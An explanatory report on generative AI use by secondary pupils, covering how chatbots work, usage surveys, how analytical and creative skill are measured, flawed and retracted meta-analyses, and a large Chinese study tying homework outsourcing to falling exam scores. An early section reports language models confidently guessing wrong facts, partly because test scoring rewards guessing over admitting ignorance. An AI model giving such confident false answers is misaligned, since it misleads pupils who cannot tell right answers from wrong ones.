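# Generative AI in secondary schools: effects on pupils' analytical and creative skills

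## The tools pupils use and how widely they use them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. Secondary school pupils, aged about 11 to 18, mostly use it through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They type a question or upload a photograph of a worksheet and get a written reply within seconds. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 most 15-year-olds in developed countries had used a chatbot for schoolwork.

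Generative AI tools can do much of the work that teachers set to build analytical skill (breaking down a problem or text, weighing evidence, drawing inferences, building an argument) and creative skill (producing ideas or work that are both new and fit for purpose). Their effect on those skills depends a good deal on the kind of tool and which part of the work a pupil gives it.

### How a language model answers, and why it can be wrong

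A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large statistical model of text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. They then train it further on examples of good answers. When a pupil asks a question, the model calculates a probability for every token that could follow, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". Recent models can also search the web, run calculations in code and write out long working before they answer, which has made them much better at school mathematics than the models of 2023.

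A model rarely gets spelling and grammar wrong because they follow patterns that recur constantly in its training text, but facts are harder. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute false but plausible answers partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as a private person's birthday, which a model cannot work out from anything else. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

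The other cause is the way developers mark their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in four chance of being right therefore earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training for high scores favours guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong.

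Newer models still make such errors. The most accurate model answered 68% of questions correctly on one test of factual recall across a range of professional subjects, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of rankings from an independent testing firm. The model declined to answer some of the remaining questions and got the others wrong.

Web search reduces errors in AI answers but does not eliminate them. For *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, tested the two AI features in Google's search engine using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. AI Mode, which works like a chatbot, correctly answered 90% to 100% of questions about current facts. When testers asked about events that had never happened, it rejected the false premise about 80% of the time. AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary search results,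 did so about half the time, and once described a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that does not exist. Right and wrong answers had the same layout and confident tone. Links to sources offer less protection than they appear to, because the software combines several web pages into one paragraph and a linked page may not support the sentence beside it. According to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*, Google objected that the prompts did not reflect typical use and that many of the results could not be reproduced.

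Chatbots are most reliable on ordinary school topics, because these fill so much of their training text. Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026), a review of the schools edition of Google's chatbot, found its answers generally accurate on mathematics problems and basic science but less helpful on specialised topics. A pupil is far more likely to get a correct solution to a quadratic equation than a correct account of how a local mill closed.

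### Three kinds of tool

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese app Doubao, answer requests directly, including requests to do homework. Google's AI Mode is also a general chatbot, though many pupils may think of it as ordinary searching.

A guided tutor gives hints, questions and feedback instead of finished answers. Khanmigo, from the education charity Khan Academy, is a well-known example. These tutors often use the same language model as a general chatbot, but the developer places standing instructions ahead of the pupil's message to withhold the solution and ask the pupil for the next step. Some developers also add further training or a store of checked solutions.

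General chatbots now have a guided tutoring setting, usually called something like "study mode". OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Gemini has Guided Learning. Common Sense Media found that Guided Learning could guide pupils through a problem by asking questions, but that they could switch back to the ordinary chatbot at any time. Even with the mode on, it wrote essays, completed problem sets and filled in uploaded worksheets when testers asked, so pupils get guided tutoring from this kind of mode only if they want it.

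A school platform gives staff control over pupils' use of AI by letting teachers set rules for it and see the conversations. It may run a general chatbot or a guided tutor. Products vary widely in how much control they provide. With the schools edition of Gemini, administrators decide which groups of pupils get access, and teachers can write custom versions with their own instructions. However, pupils can leave a custom version for the standard chatbot at any time, so teachers without administrator rights cannot enforce those instructions. Nor can they read the stored transcripts, which are open only to administrators.

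### How many pupils use AI, and for what

The broadest figures come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies sat the 2025 round. Its questionnaire asked how often they used chatbots for four schoolwork purposes: summarising a text, doing preliminary research, drafting written assignments and, more vaguely, "to help me learn". In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% of pupils across OECD countries said they never or almost never used chatbots for any of the four. The other 86% used them more often for at least one. According to the OECD, 46% used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and about one in five pupils used AI almost daily.

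The 86% figure includes pupils who tried a chatbot only once or twice in a year, so it is a poor guide to regular use. Pupils most often used AI for help with learning, followed by research, then drafting, then summarising. In 20 countries and economies, more than half of pupils used AI to draft assignments no more than twice a year. Frequent users tended to come from better-off homes and non-users from poorer ones, which is one reason to compare their test scores cautiously.

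"To help me learn" could mean asking for an explanation of photosynthesis or asking for the answer to question 4. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) separates the two. Between 30 April and 14 May 2026, the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Among those users, 63% got answers from it in at least one of three ways:

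- 35% took an answer and corrected or improved it from what they knew
- 31% took an answer and reworded it to sound like themselves
- 25% used the answer as it stood

A larger share, 77%, used AI for help other than direct answers. 45% asked for initial ideas, 43% checked an answer after finishing the work, and 40% asked for feedback on an answer they had written. One 15-year-old in Texas told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he has the chatbot make practice test questions and works out the answers himself.

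The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users do both, and a school cannot neatly divide its pupils into those who copy and those who study. The 25% who use answers unchanged make up about one in six American teenagers. NORC did not ask how often they do it, and pupils may well under-report something their school forbids. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly 60% of American teenagers said that pupils at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. This measures what teenagers believe about one another, which may be higher than the true rate.

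Pupils who use AI for schoolwork mostly use general chatbots. In the Common Sense Media survey, 68% of them used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 41% used reading or writing assistants such as Grammarly, and 14% used AI tutors. Blocking AI on school networks and devices has a limited effect. Of the same pupils, 44% had run into a block, and 59% of those, or about a quarter of all the pupils who used AI for schoolwork, had switched to their own phone or laptop.

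Other headline figures measure different kinds of use. Common Sense Media (2026) also reports that 86% of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used AI in some form. This figure covers far more than schoolwork, and its match with PISA's is a coincidence. Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time.

### Two ideas from learning science

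Cognitive offloading means handing a mental step to a tool instead of doing it oneself, as people do when they write a shopping list. In a physics lesson, a calculator can do the long division so that the pupil can concentrate on the forces, but in a lesson on long division it removes the practice the pupil needs. Whether offloading helps or harms therefore depends on what the pupil is there to learn, and a teacher has to decide what that is before judging any use of AI.

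Desirable difficulties, a term from the psychologist Robert Bjork, are efforts that feel slow and make mistakes more likely during practice but produce lasting learning. Examples include recalling a fact from memory instead of rereading it, and mixing different types of problem in one exercise. Doug Rohrer and colleagues tested mixing in a randomised trial with 54 American seventh-grade mathematics classes (pupils aged 12 or 13). Some classes did assignments that mixed problem types, while others practised one type at a time. On a surprise test a month after the work ended, the pupils with mixed practice scored 61% and the others 38%.

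Pupils have trouble seeing this benefit while they practise, because smooth practice feels like progress. Not every difficulty is desirable, however. A pupil who lacks the knowledge to begin, or who does not understand the question, gains little from spending longer on it, and a timely hint can make the effort useful.

### One algebra problem, three tools

A school sells 120 tickets for a play. Adults pay £8 and pupils pay £5, and the takings come to £720. How many adults came?

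The pupil first chooses an unknown, say *a* for the number of adults, which makes the number of pupils 120 − *a*. The pupil then turns the story into an equation, which many find the hardest step: 8*a* + 5(120 − *a*) = 720. Expanding the bracket gives 3*a* + 600 = 720, so *a* = 40. Finally, the pupil checks the answer against the story. The 40 adults pay £320 and the 80 pupils pay £400, which makes £720.

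Suppose the pupil wrongly expands the bracket as 600 − *a*. The answer is then about 17.1 adults, and a pupil who habitually checks answers will notice that something is wrong. The table shows who does each step. Its last column assumes a platform with a guided tutor, which the teacher has set to give no help until the pupil types in an equation.

| Step | General chatbot | Guided tutor | School platform with the teacher's rule |
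|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the unknown | Tool | Pupil, after a prompt | Pupil alone |
| Write the equation | Tool | Pupil, with hints | Pupil alone |
| Expand and solve | Tool | Pupil; tool points to the faulty line | Pupil; tool points to the faulty line |
| Check against the story | Tool, or nobody | Pupil, if the tool asks for it | Pupil; teacher can read the attempt |

A pupil using a general chatbot need only photograph the question and copy the answer. When Common Sense Media gave Google's AI Mode a worksheet, the tool put all the answers in a table and offered a full explanation as an option.

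With the guided tutor, the pupil does the algebra, but the tutor finds the mistake and chooses the next step. A pupil who always waits for a prompt about the bracket gets no practice in noticing that 17.1 cannot be the number of adults at a play. On the school platform, the pupil at least attempts the hardest step alone, and a teacher who sees from the conversations that half the class made the same mistake can go over brackets again the next morning.

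### Current models and older trials

Current models can do nearly any written homework, so a pupil with a phone can avoid doing it themselves. Common Sense Media gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half of them mathematics problem sets and half humanities essays, and it completed every one in a form ready to hand in. The testers did not report marks, so the result is weak evidence of quality.

Research on learning moves more slowly than the models. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that a review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools found only 20 high-quality studies that could show a causal effect on learning. Many of the published trials used models from 2023 to 2025, so measurements such as how often a tutor's hints were wrong may already be out of date. A finding that pupils learn less when they skip practice should last longer, because it depends mainly on how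 pupils learn, and models that do homework better make practice easier to skip.

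## Defining and measuring analytical and creative skill

An essay written at home may reflect the pupil's ability, a chatbot's, or both. To judge whether AI has strengthened or weakened a skill, a school needs a clear definition of the skill and a test in which pupils cannot use AI to produce their answers.

### Analytical skill

Suppose a newspaper reports that schools that banned phones got better exam results, and concludes that phone bans raise results. A pupil who thinks this conclusion through uses the four main parts of analytical skill.

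Analysis means identifying the claim's conclusion (bans raise results), its evidence (schools with bans did better) and its unstated assumption (the schools were otherwise alike). Evaluation means judging the evidence, for instance by asking how many schools the reporter counted and who picked them. Inference means working out what follows, for instance that the bans may have changed nothing if the schools with bans already had better results. Argument means building one's own case, with reasons in a sensible order and an answer to the strongest objection. In 1990, the philosopher Peter Facione got 46 experts to agree on a similar list, which also included checking one's own reasoning.

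Standard critical-thinking tests cover analysis, evaluation and inference, usually with multiple-choice questions. In the Watson-Glaser test, the candidate reads a short passage and marks each proposed conclusion as true, probably true, probably false, false or impossible to judge. In the school version of the Cornell test, pupils read about explorers on a newly discovered planet and decide whether a new fact supports a theory and which reports to believe. These tests are quick to mark, and every marker reaches the same score. But a pupil who can find the flaw in someone else's argument may still write a poor argument of their own. Scores also tend to change little after a few weeks of teaching, so a short trial can miss a real difference in skill.

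Teachers usually assess argument by setting an essay and marking it against a rubric, a table that describes weak, middling and strong work on each criterion. Separate marks for evidence, treatment of objections and style are useful because AI may help with one and not another. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a Stanford review of November 2026, describe a trial in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either generative AI or traditional resources. When the students later wrote without AI, the AI group did better on style, clarity and relevance, but its essays were no better overall. Markers can also give a fluent essay more credit than its reasoning deserves, so two people should mark each essay independently, without knowing who had used AI.

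In mathematics and science, a problem is a better test of analysis if the pupil has to work out which method to use. If the problem about play tickets appears on a worksheet headed "Forming linear equations", the pupil knows from the heading to form an equation. In a mixed paper, between a question on ratio and one on probability, the pupil must first recognise that the problem calls for one. The mixed exercises in Rohrer's trial gave pupils practice in choosing the method.

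### Creative skill

Creative work has to be both new and fit for its purpose, which rules out a random string of words as well as a copied textbook answer. For schoolwork, "new" normally means new to the pupil or the class, since few 13-year-olds will have an idea that nobody has had before.

Divergent thinking is coming up with many ideas. The usual test asks for as many uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a brick. Suppose a pupil suggests building a wall, building a barbecue, building a bench, holding a door open and grinding the brick up for red paint. Fluency is the number of usable ideas, here five. Flexibility is the number of different categories, here three (building, weight and pigment). Originality depends on how rare an idea is in the group. One common rule gives a point for any idea that fewer than 5% of the group had, so the paint idea earns a point if only one pupil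 in 30 thought of it. A chatbot can list 50 uses in seconds, so a fluency score doesn't measure the pupil's own skill if a chatbot is available during the test.

Convergent thinking is finding the idea that fits. In one test, people see three words, such as cottage, Swiss and cake, and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them (cheese). In class, a pupil with ten ideas for an experiment on plant growth has to find the one that would answer the question with the equipment available. A pupil who asks a chatbot for the ten ideas and then chooses well has practised convergent thinking but not much divergent thinking. In the 2022 PISA creative thinking test, which drew on both, 15-year-olds had to come up with several different ideas, come up with one original idea and improve someone else's idea.

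Researchers often score finished stories, designs or music by expert rating, a method the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Several people who know the field rate every piece independently, comparing the pieces with one another instead of working from a checklist. If the raters broadly agree, their average rating becomes the score. This method comes closer to what teachers mean by creative work than counting how many uses a pupil can think of for a brick, but it takes much more time.

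Ratings of individual pieces can miss a change in collective diversity, which is how much the work differs from pupil to pupil. Researchers measure it by comparing every pair of pieces, often with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates how close the lists are. A teacher can make a similar comparison by hand. In this invented example, four pupils each write two stories about a locked door, one without AI and one with it, and a panel rates each story out of 10.

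| Pupil | Without AI | Rating | With AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | A flooded kitchen; the hero runs away | 5 | A library of memories; the hero forgives a parent | 7 |
| Beth | A sleeping bear; the hero makes a friend | 6 | A library of memories; the hero forgives a parent | 7 |
| Carl | His own classroom; it was all a dream | 4 | A garden outside time; the hero forgives a parent | 6 |
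| Dina | A shop for lost things; the hero runs away | 5 | A library of memories; the hero leaves the key for a stranger | 8 |

Every pupil's rating went up, and the average rose from 5 to 7, but the stories became more alike. Four stories make six pairs, and each pair can match on what lies behind the door and on the ending, which gives twelve possible matches. Without AI there is one match (8%), the two heroes who run away. With AI there are six (50%), because three pairs share the library and three share the forgiven parent. A rater who saw only one of the AI stories could not notice this similarity. Experiments with adult writers have found the same pattern of higher ratings and greater similarity in real stories.

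### Four measurements

Any of these tests can produce quite different results depending on when pupils take it and whether they have AI at the time.

| Measurement | Conditions | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | AI available | How good the work of pupil and tool together is | The pupil may have learned nothing |
| Immediate unaided performance | No AI, straight after the work | What the pupil can do while it is fresh | The pupil may soon forget it |
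| Delayed unaided performance | No AI, weeks or months later | What the pupil has kept | The questions may be the familiar ones |
| Transfer | No AI, on a kind of problem the pupil has not practised | Whether the pupil can use the learning elsewhere | Low scores are common even after good teaching |

Assisted performance is worth measuring if the aim is to teach pupils to produce good work with AI, but it is a bad measure of what they can do alone. A second invented example shows this. A teacher randomly splits 60 pupils into two groups of 30. For three weeks, both groups write analyses of newspaper articles, one with a general chatbot and the other without. Two weeks later, all the pupils take a test without AI.

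| | Chatbot group's average | Comparison group's average | SD | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last practice piece (chatbot group still has AI) | 74 | 62 | 12 | +1.0 SD |
| Test two weeks later (nobody has AI) | 55 | 61 | 15 | −0.4 SD |

The effect is the chatbot group's average mark minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of marks within a group. For the practice piece this is (74 − 62) ÷ 12 = 1.0, and for the test it is (55 − 61) ÷ 15 = −0.4. If marks follow a bell curve, an average pupil from the chatbot group would score higher than about 25 of the 30 comparison pupils on the practice piece, but only about 10 of the 30 on the test.

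Judged by practice marks alone, the chatbot would look like a great success. The chatbot group's drop from 74 in practice to 55 on the test is no better as a measure, because the test may have been harder. Only a comparison with pupils who sat the same test allows for that, and with groups this small, a gap of 0.4 SD could still be due to chance. The same reversal happened in a real classroom trial with about 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey.

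### How much strong evidence there is

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) gives details of the 20 strong causal studies mentioned earlier, which came from 818 papers that a Stanford group had collected by October 2025. Researchers in these studies either randomly assigned people to a tool or compared carefully chosen groups. Most of the other papers either described how people used AI or tested the software itself.

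Fourteen of the 20 studies concerned tools for learners, and half of those took place in universities. The other seven involved high school pupils: two in the UK, two in Germany, one in Turkey, one in Brazil and one across Belgium and Spain. Four of the seven were about mathematics or physics, two about essays and one about reading. The Brazilian trial, from 2021, tested automated feedback that predates ChatGPT. Fesler and colleagues list no test of creative skill among the main results of any of the seven.

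By the end of June 2026, the collection had grown to 1,686 papers. Walker and colleagues added 32 strong causal studies, bringing the total of such studies to 52, of which 42 concern learners' use of AI. Five of the new studies took place in American schools, but most involved university students or other adults, and the most common subjects were science and computing. Some found that gains lasted, but their follow-up tests came only three days to a week later. It is still unknown whether any AI tool produces learning that lasts for months.

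Public exams allow researchers to measure, on a far larger scale, what pupils can do unaided. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) compares areas of the United States by how much their ChatGPT traffic fell when schools closed for the summer in 2023 and 2024. A bigger fall suggests heavier use for schoolwork. Pupils in areas with bigger falls did not score meaningfully better or worse than pupils elsewhere. This is some evidence against a collapse in learning, but a regional average can hide individual pupils' gains and losses, and the models have improved a great deal since.

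### The meta-analyses and the retraction

Meta-analyses give much more favourable figures. They average the results of many studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, and usually report Hedges' *g*, which is the effect in SDs as calculated above, adjusted slightly for small groups.

In the best-known meta-analysis, published in May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD and "higher-order thinking" by 0.457 SD. Higher-order thinking is a loose term for skills such as analysis, evaluation and creation. Wang and Fan recommended that schools and universities adopt ChatGPT. The journal later retracted the paper. By then its website had recorded 492,000 visits to the paper, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

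The journal retracted Wang and Fan's (2025) meta-analysis on 22 April 2026. The retraction notice cited unspecified discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* had already reported numerous mistakes in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. František Bartoš and colleagues had also reanalysed the same data within six days of the meta-analysis's publication, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*.

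Bartoš and colleagues objected on the grounds of publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a clear benefit, and a small study finds one only if its result happens to be large. In 33 of the 51 studies, fewer than 35 people used ChatGPT. If small studies that find no clear benefit go unpublished, the average of the published ones is too high. Statisticians look for signs of this bias, such as small studies reporting bigger effects than large ones, and estimate what the average would have been with the missing studies included. After this correction, Bartoš and colleagues found much smaller effects and no remaining evidence of a benefit.

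### What else pushes the averages up

The studies included in a meta-analysis can themselves be flawed, and correcting for missing studies does not fix this. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) reread the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and behind a similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had reported an effect of 0.70 SD. Wang and Fan's 51 studies included a duplicate, a retracted study, one that compared no groups and one that was itself a meta-analysis. In two more, the learners never used ChatGPT themselves. That left 46 comparisons between a ChatGPT group and another group.

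In eight of the 46, the ChatGPT group still had ChatGPT during the final test. Similarly, in a translation study in Deng's collection, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other by hand. Results like these measure assisted performance but are averaged as if they measured learning, which is like counting the invented class above as +1.0 SD instead of −0.4. Even a few such results can noticeably raise the average. If eight studies find an unaided effect of 0.2 SD and two find an assisted effect of 1.0 SD, the simple average is 0.36 SD, nearly double the unaided figure.

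Ten more of the 46 had no direct measure of learning. Such studies often used questionnaires about motivation, confidence or how much people felt they had learned. A pupil who agrees with "I consider several points of view before deciding" is giving an opinion of their own thinking, and a tool that makes work feel easier can raise that opinion without improving the thinking. In a trial with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England, which Fesler and colleagues summarise, pupils preferred studying a text with a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but they understood and remembered less than when they took notes.

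Comparison groups were often weak too. If one group gets feedback from ChatGPT and the other gets none, the study may only have shown that feedback helps. Lawson and colleagues could confirm similar teaching methods in just four of the 46 comparisons. In 17 the methods differed, nearly always in favour of the ChatGPT group, and in the other 25 the papers gave too little detail to tell. ChatGPT users did significantly better on a direct, unaided test in 18 comparisons, but only two of these had groups that clearly matched on method, practice and time. Poor reporting accounts for much of the low number of confirmed matches. If every unclear case is counted as having similar teaching methods, the total rises from four to 29.

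The case against short studies rests more on learning science than on these data. A test at the end of a single session should overstate the tool's benefit, because the tool is still a novelty and pupils have not had time to forget. But in mathematics, at least, longer use is associated with larger effects. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) estimates an effect of 0.39 SD after one hour with AI and a further 0.14 SD each time the hours double. Longer use is not a test of lasting learning, however, and only three of the paper's 37 studies tested pupils again after a delay.

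### Whether any of the gains survive

The problems with the evidence extend beyond one retracted paper. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and others, covers 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and finds severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Bartoš and colleagues still think it plausible that AI helps learning, but consider the evidence too poor to support recommendations to schools (quoted in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*).

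Some researchers defend the positive results. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) acknowledges that smaller studies found larger effects, but treats its main finding as safe because more than 4,500 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to overturn it. That calculation only tests whether the average effect differs from zero, so it would not show whether a large effect had shrunk to a trivial one. A better defence comes from *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming and separates what people produce with AI from what they learn. Its results did not differ significantly between studies with a high and a low risk of bias.

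For school mathematics, the most useful figures come from Strohmaier and colleagues, who update their meta-analysis every two months and remove studies later found to be unsound. They dropped one study from the November 2026 version because it had reused another team's data without saying so. This version covers 6,061 learners of all ages and finds an average effect of 0.52 SD, with no sign of publication bias. The estimate is 0.33 SD for secondary pupils and 0.35 SD for studies that randomly assigned individuals. The effect was much larger when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons (0.68 SD) than when it replaced the teacher (0.09 SD), although those studies may have differed in other ways.

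These estimates are believable partly because they are modest, but they average over very different uses of AI. The true effect appears to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.42. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.52, roughly one study in nine would have a true effect below zero, meaning pupils learned less with AI than without it. A school choosing a tool therefore needs results for that tool, used as the school intends to use it, and an average for mathematics is of little use in predicting the effect on essays and stories.

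## What happens when pupils use AI for homework as they choose

In most trials, researchers pick the AI tool and decide when pupils use it. At home, pupils make these choices themselves, and nobody sees how much of the work they leave to the AI. The largest study of this unguided use, from China, found that pupils got better homework marks after they started using AI but did much worse in exams.

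In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils aged about 12 to 18 in a county of more than a million people in central China. The pupils attended nine schools, which taught about 90% of the county's secondary pupils. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of results, up to June 2025, from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. For most pupils, it also had weekly homework marks and the times when they opened and submitted each assignment online.

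In late June 2025 the bureau asked pupils whether they used generative AI, when they had started and how many hours a week they spent on it. About 80% used it, mostly through Chinese general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Hardly any had used it in 2022, and adoption sped up in September 2024 and again in January 2025, as better Chinese models came out. The most common subjects were maths (66% of pupils) and English (55%).

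### How difference-in-differences works

A simple comparison of users and non-users in June 2025 could mislead, because the two groups might have differed all along. Comparing users' scores before and after they started could mislead too, because some months' exams are harder than others. Difference-in-differences is a method that combines the two comparisons. Here it is with invented scores for pupils who started using AI in October 2024:

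1. In September, the last month before they started, these pupils averaged 101.
2. By April, six months after they started, they averaged 79, a change of −22.
3. Over the same months, pupils who never used AI went from 100 to 98, a change of −2.
4. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second: −22 − (−2) = −20.

The non-users' scores changed by −2, perhaps because the April exam was harder, and the comparison assumes that the other pupils' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison for each month in which pupils started using AI, then averaged the results by the time since they started.

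Although the method allows one group to start ahead of the other, it assumes that both groups' scores would have risen and fallen together without AI. Researchers can't test this directly, but in the months before pupils started using AI, the two groups' exam averages moved together and were only about 0.2% apart.

### Better homework, worse exams

The researchers rescaled all scores so that pupils who were not using AI at the time averaged 100. A 20% fall is therefore a fall of 20 points.

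| Outcome | Pupils compared with non-users | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months after starting | −19 minutes, from 64 to about 45 |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% (1.4 SD) |
| Senior high school entrance exam | All AI users | −7% |
| Senior high school entrance exam | Two or more years after starting | −24% (1.5 SD) |
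| University entrance exam | All AI users | −7% |
| University entrance exam | Two or more years after starting | −18% (1.3 SD) |

Monthly exam scores fell gradually for about six months and then levelled off. The entrance exams cover several years of work, including lessons from before a pupil started using AI, so a slower fall in those scores makes sense. They are also the better test of analytical skill, because the monthly exams often repeat the kind of question set for homework, while a mathematics question in an entrance exam may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use. The study did not measure creative skill.

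The SD figures are so large partly because they are based on each pupil's average across all subjects, which varies much less between pupils than marks in a single subject. In mathematics alone, monthly exam scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still a very large effect for education research.

Social sciences fell most, by an average of 27%, with especially large falls in politics and geography. Science and mathematics subjects fell by about 22%, English by 17% and Chinese by 9%. The order was much the same in the entrance exams.

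Younger pupils lost more than older ones (24% against 17%). Teachers said that older pupils had more supervised work and used AI less freely. The third of pupils with the best marks before AI lost more than the third with the lowest marks (24% against 16%). Boys lost slightly more than girls, mainly because they used AI for more hours, by their own account.

### Homework outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the loss to homework outsourcing, in which AI produces the homework and the pupil skips the practice. They could not see what pupils typed into their chatbots, so they inferred outsourcing from how long pupils spent on assignments. Pupils without AI generally took at least 50 minutes over an assignment, and those who took longer tended to do better in exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. These pupils had very high homework marks, about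 what a chatbot would have scored on similar questions, and very low exam marks.

The researchers counted AI users as outsourcing their homework if they averaged less than 50 minutes. By this measure, 58% of AI users outsourced, rising to 81% among those who had used AI for more than five months. Half of these longer-term users averaged under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing.

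AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. They also got higher homework marks, which suggests they did use AI for the work. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not just the strongest pupils.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that making pupils spend an hour on homework would lead them to learn normally. The pupils who kept up their hours may have had stricter parents or known better ways to study with AI. A pupil with neither advantage could finish the worksheet with AI and spend the extra 20 minutes watching videos.

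Separate evidence of outsourcing comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes a study that compared time spent on word problems, which learners can paste into a chatbot, with time spent on graphing problems, which require them to draw in the programme. From early 2023, learners spent less and less time on word problems but about the same time on graphing problems. By late 2025, one group was spending 31% less time on word problems. A general loss of interest in mathematics would probably have reduced the time spent on both.

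### Whether AI caused the fall

Outside reactions to the Chinese study have mostly been favourable. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the evidence alarming. Cognitive Resonance's *the 50 percent problem*, an essay by a critic of AI in schools, reports that three education researchers reviewed the method and approved of it. However, the essay overstates one result by saying that about half of all pupils fully outsourced their homework. The study's figure is half of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months.

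The researchers ran a long list of checks, and the 20% fall survived them:

- Several other statistical methods gave nearly the same figure.
- Teachers might have set easier monthly exams as their classes fell behind. On county-wide exams, where every school sat the same paper, the fall was 23%.
- AI users might have distracted their classmates and so spoiled the comparison. But non-users did no worse in classes where more pupils used AI.
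- Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

One would expect the last result if AI caused the loss, but also if pupils who had given up on school used AI the most.

The main weakness of any study that lets pupils choose whether to use AI is that a pupil can start using it for a reason that also affects exam results. AI users and non-users had similar family backgrounds and earlier scores, but this similarity does not rule out such a reason. Suppose a girl loses interest in school in October, stops revising and gets a chatbot to do her homework. The method would attribute the whole fall in her marks to AI. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five pupils who were not using AI had their scores fall by more than 20 points within six months. If ordinary crises often caused such falls, many more non-users should have had one,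 especially in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used AI.

#### Doubtful starting dates

Pupils reported their own starting dates. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each app, but the researchers do not know who did so. Scores did not begin to fall before the reported dates, so few pupils can have given a date much later than the true one. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build up more slowly than it did, but would not change its final size.

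The earliest start dates that pupils reported are hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues estimate the effect for each month, five months after pupils started using AI. Their first estimate, for February 2023, covers pupils who said they had started in September 2022. That was two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which pupils in mainland China could reach only by getting round a block, and 11 months before Doubao appeared. Yet the estimated loss was about 25% in early 2023, compared with 16% in June 2025, when chatbots were far better at homework.

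The researchers suggest that pupils or teachers have since adapted to AI. But that would not explain how tools that barely existed lowered pupils' marks by a quarter. Some pupils may have meant an older kind of homework app or misremembered the date. Part of the estimated effect may also have nothing to do with AI.

The same doubt applies to the falls of 18% and 24% in the entrance exams. Pupils with at least two years of use by June 2025 had started by June 2023, before Doubao came out and when few pupils in the county used AI. Those figures are therefore based on a small group whose start dates are questionable. The 7% fall for all users is more reliable, since most of them started later. A simpler comparison, which takes account of pupils' earlier exam scores, gives a fall of about 5%.

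#### An effect larger than the lost practice

Pupils in the county studied for 42 to 44 hours a week, including lessons. Faster homework saved them 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or about 5% to 6% of that time, but their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues offer several reasons why scores fell so much when pupils lost so little study time. Pupils learn more from an hour of homework than from an hour of rereading. Those who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other work too, and a pupil who has not understood September's lessons will learn less from October's. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure how much each contributed.

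The differences between subjects are also odd. The biggest losses were in politics and geography, yet only 30% to 40% of pupils said they used AI for subjects other than mathematics and English. So at most half of the AI users can have used it for either subject. If only those pupils lost marks, the average loss of 27% would mean that they lost more than half of their marks. More likely, pupils under-reported their use, or AI users neglected subjects in which they did not use it.

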